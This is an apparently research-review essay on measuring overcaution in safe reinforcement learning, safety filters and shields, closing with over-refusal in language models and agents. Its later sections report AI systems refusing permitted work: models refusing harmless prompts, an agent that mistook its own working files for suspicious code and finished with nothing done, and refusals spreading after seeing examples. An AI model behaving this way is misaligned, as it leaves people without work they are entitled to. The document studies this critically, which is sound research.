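| SB-TRPO, 860 | 0 (the robot falls at once) | −0.02 |
| FOCOPS, 970 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling, 1,740 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ceiling, 1,740 | 1,000 (the robot balances) | 1.16 |

The same robot's score ranges from faultless in the first row to worse than doing nothing in the last, so anyone who reports such a score has to define "doing nothing" and, ideally, measure it.

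The best safe policy is almost never known, so overcaution scores rely on a reference policy that may not be the best. If an agent earns more than an idle one, a better reference always raises its score, so the published score is a lower bound on its overcaution. For example, CPO's 0.87 on Car Circle could rise if someone found a higher-earning policy that is just as safe.

The score can also be undefined. On Point Goal, every algorithm that kept violations to 15% of episodes or fewer had a negative safe reward. The best known policy within that limit is therefore to do nothing, which makes the denominator zero. An undefined score doesn't show whether the task can't be done that safely or nobody has found out how.

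Shaped rewards cause a subtler problem. In the Goal tasks, the rewards that Safety-Gymnasium gives for getting closer to the goal add up to

$$\beta\,(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}}),$$

where $D$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a constant. A robot that drives up to a goal and stops just short of it, because a hazard is nearby, collects nearly all of this reward without finishing. It would look less overcautious than it is. Counting completed goals avoids this, at the price of treating a robot that almost arrives like one that never sets off.

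### Safe actions that a filter blocks

A safety filter's overcaution can be measured one decision at a time. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a planner that steers a simulated ball through a maze containing a block. The filter works from a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise the camera image. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

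The experiment compared three ways of producing the summary. Conformal prediction set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. In the table, a run counts as stopped if the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

| Network that produces the summary | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Runs stopped | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
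| The planner's own | 1.8% | 30.2% | 61% | 39% |
| The planner's own, also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 31.8% | 68% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 16.1% | 22% | 72% |

All three filters had the same limit and missed about the same share of hazards, so strictness can't explain why two of them refused twice as many safe actions. The planner's network had dropped the block from its summary, although the block was visible in the image. A filter without the block's position has to refuse safe and dangerous actions alike. But the third filter collided more often, in 7% of runs, compared with 4% and 1% for the others. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of runs ended in a collision.

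Mootz and colleagues also prove a minimum for this kind of overcaution. They group similar recorded situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. With the planner's own summary, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44% to 46% for the separate network. Finer cells give lower figures, and a trained filter can make distinctions within a cell, so the minimum is more useful for ranking summaries than for predicting how often a real filter will refuse.

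How often a filter refuses safe actions also depends on the share of hazards it is allowed to miss. When Mootz and colleagues lowered that share from 2% to 0.2%, the filter that used the planner's own summary went from refusing 30.2% of safe actions to refusing 66.8%. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4%. False-alarm rates are therefore comparable only between filters that miss the same share of hazards.

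An operator may care more about the share of blocked actions that were safe. About 17% of the recorded actions were hazards. Given this and the published rates, roughly 60% of the actions blocked by the first filter were safe, as were 45% of those blocked by the third. This share depends heavily on how common hazards are. If only 1% of actions were hazardous, about 97% of the first filter's blocks would be false alarms, even though the filter would be no worse.

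How much a safety filter, or shield, blocks also depends on the agent. Heck, Macák and colleagues measured the share of an agent's actions that different shields allow in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026). In one task, a delivery drone had to keep its chance of a crash below 20%. A classical shield, which blocks any action that adds even a tiny risk, allowed 16% of the actions of an agent that ignored safety and 99% of a timid agent's actions.

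A new shield, proved to keep the drone's crash risk to at most 20%, allowed 74% of actions when the agent ignored safety. The crash risk was 20% with this shield and zero with the classical one, which used none of the allowed risk. Unused risk is a sign of overcaution that can be measured without a reward function, but it doesn't show whether the blocked actions would have helped with the task.

Some of a shield's overcaution is unavoidable. Suppose the limit on accident probability is 50%, and an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a lever that always causes an accident. An agent that would pull the lever in only one room is within the limit, while one that would pull it in both exceeds it. When an agent reaches for a lever, the shield has no way to tell which kind of agent it is. Allowing both levers lets the second kind exceed the limit, but blocking either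 one interferes with an agent that would have pulled only that lever. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe agents.

### Timeouts, harm from inaction and severity

Averages can hide an agent that freezes only some of the time. Suppose one delivery robot always takes the detour, with an average reward of 6 and a risk of 0.5%. Another advances on 60% of trips and waits until the other trips time out, with the same average reward and a risk of 0.6%. Both have an overcaution score of 0.4, but the second robot fails to deliver 40% of its parcels, which a count of timeouts would show.

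Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, argue for publishing the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. Their robot can stop, back up to an earlier position, look for a new plan, or call a human operator, and they want a separate rate for each of these fallbacks. A robot that often replans may only be slow, while one that often calls for help could overwhelm its operators, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

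None of these figures records harm caused by waiting. For that, the true risk of what the agent did can be compared with the lowest true risk available to it:

$$H = R(a) - \min_{a'} R(a').$$

After the vans arrive, waiting has a risk of 0.05 and the detour 0.005, so $H$ is 0.045. Insulin studies already report the two kinds of harm separately, as time with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL and time above 180 mg/dL. Most robot benchmarks can't do this. They count only collisions and similar violations by the robot, so a stalled robot that blocks an ambulance adds nothing to the count.

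Violations also differ in severity, which matters when a cautious agent commits few but serious ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs. The longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. The paper's measure divides the longest stretch in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest result from each round of training, and averages these over rounds. In a 50-step episode, the two paths' shares would be 0.16 and 0.06.

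A long stay in a forbidden zone is often worse than several brief touches, but not always, since a crash at full speed may last a single step. Another common measure is the average cost of the worst episodes. In one case, ten episodes might each cost 10, while in another, nine cost nothing and one costs 100. The mean is 10 in both cases, but the worst tenth averages 10 in the first and 100 in the second. This measure catches rare disasters, provided the cost of a step reflects the damage done.

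### A test with four shifts

All these measures describe an agent in one set of conditions. Researchers could run the missing experiment on loose bounds in a small simulator where they can calculate the true risk of every action.

They would train several copies of an agent with the same algorithm, the same dangers and the same limit. Each copy would train against a bound

$$U_k(a) = R(a) + k\,s(a),$$

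with $k$ set to 0, 1, 2 and 4, for example. The first copy has an exact bound and the others have increasingly loose ones. The slack $s(a)$ should differ between actions, since equal slack would only mimic a stricter limit.

Researchers could train further copies on the exact bound, with limits strict enough that their true risk in training matches that of the loosely bounded copies. If the two groups behave alike after a shift, the loose bound has no effect beyond that of a stricter limit. In a small simulator, researchers can also calculate the best policy for each bound and check whether training found it, which would expose failures of optimisation. Heck and colleagues' shields might suit a version of this test, since several guarantee the same limit but allow very different shares of actions.

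The researchers would then remove the bound, leaving only the learned caution, and apply four changes. The delivery robot's predicted behaviour under each kind of caution is as follows.

| Change after training | Useful caution | Degenerate caution | Brittle caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard disappears: the square is empty | Crosses, soon by the direct route | Keeps waiting | No accidents, so it can't be detected |
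| The hazard looks different: people carry umbrellas | Avoids them and crosses | Keeps waiting, without accidents | Hits people it doesn't recognise |
| The hazard is of a new kind: cyclists | Slows down or detours, and crosses | Keeps waiting, without accidents | Hits cyclists |
| Waiting becomes dangerous: vans use the pavement | Moves away and crosses | Keeps waiting and gets hit | Gets hit if its safety relied on waiting |

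The idle robot would score best on a test that used only hazards that look new and new kinds of hazard, and counted only accidents. Including the empty square and the vans reveals its overcaution. The best safe policy changes with each shift, so overcaution has to be scored against a new reference policy each time. The robot must also be able to perceive the change, because otherwise its score would reflect the limits of its sensors rather than its caution.

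If training with loose bounds produces useful caution, accidents with umbrellas and cyclists should become rarer as $k$ rises, while the overcaution score stays low. If it produces degenerate caution, the score should jump towards 1 at some value of $k$, much as accuracy collapsed when Jovanović and colleagues widened their intervals. The experiment needs several values of $k$ to catch such a jump and many random seeds to tell it from chance.

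### Over-refusal in language models

Chatbot researchers have put more effort than roboticists into distinguishing caution from mere inaction. A language model that refuses harmless requests is said to *over-refuse*. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as a question about how to kill a person. A model must answer the safe prompts and refuse the unsafe ones to do well, so it cannot pass by refusing everything or answering everything. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, apparently because it reacted to individual words.

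*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process by using a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones, with three other models voting on whether each was safe. The benchmark also includes about 1,000 especially hard safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing hard safe ones was 0.89, so greater safety seemed to bring more over-refusal.

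A later audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), found no such link. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03. The table gives some of the audit's results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
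| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two studies measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmless and toxic prompts, so a general readiness to refuse raises both counts. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing if it gives a harmless answer to a toxic prompt. The studies also covered largely different models. Still, Qwen's results show that a model can have both low over-refusal and low harm, and Airavata's results show that frequent refusals may fail to prevent harmful answers.

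*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models on prompts from ten public benchmarks and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they show little difference between the models. Newer sets are meant to be harder. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts, with the words likely to trigger a refusal marked, and a second set of multi-turn conversations. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used two other paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest.

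Over-refusal remains common in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of biology prompts overall and 91.7% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the benign prompts. The benign-prompt figures are imprecise because they come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

Some overcaution is deliberate. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its model Claude Fable 5.1, knowing that they would block some harmless uses. These classifiers still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier on a more detailed account of what is harmless, so that it triggers on many fewer benign requests and still generally catches harmful ones.

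The harm a safety filter does by refusing a task also depends on whether its fallback can do that task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included answers from an older model that took over after a refusal, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

Language-model agents can idle much as robots do. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, found that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for suspicious third-party code, refused to edit them, and finished with no work done. Caution can also spread from one task to another. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B at first refused none of a set of legitimate tasks, but it refused 14.8% after seeing 20 examples of refusals. Qwen3-30B's refusal rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points.

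### What robot benchmarks could borrow

Developers train models to refuse using examples and feedback, without calculating a formal upper bound on the harm an answer could do. Over-refusal rates are therefore not evidence about the effects of loose bounds, but the method of matched pairs would work for any cautious system.

Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in their maze. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, speed and action, but the block's position differs, so the action is dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter with the separate network rejected the action in the dangerous scene and accepted it in the safe one in 86% of pairs. The filter that used the planner's own summary never did this. It rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116.

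Neither an idle agent nor a reckless one can do well on such pairs. An agent that refuses at random with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of them right, which is at most a quarter. In Safety Gymnasium, each pair could place a hazard on the robot's route in one version and just beside it in the other, and the score would be how often the robot avoids the first and drives past the second. Sorting the pairs by type, as XSTest does with its prompts, would show whether a robot is overcautious about narrow gaps, say, or about anything that moves. Designers would have to keep adding harder pairs, since XSTest became too easy for leading models within a year.
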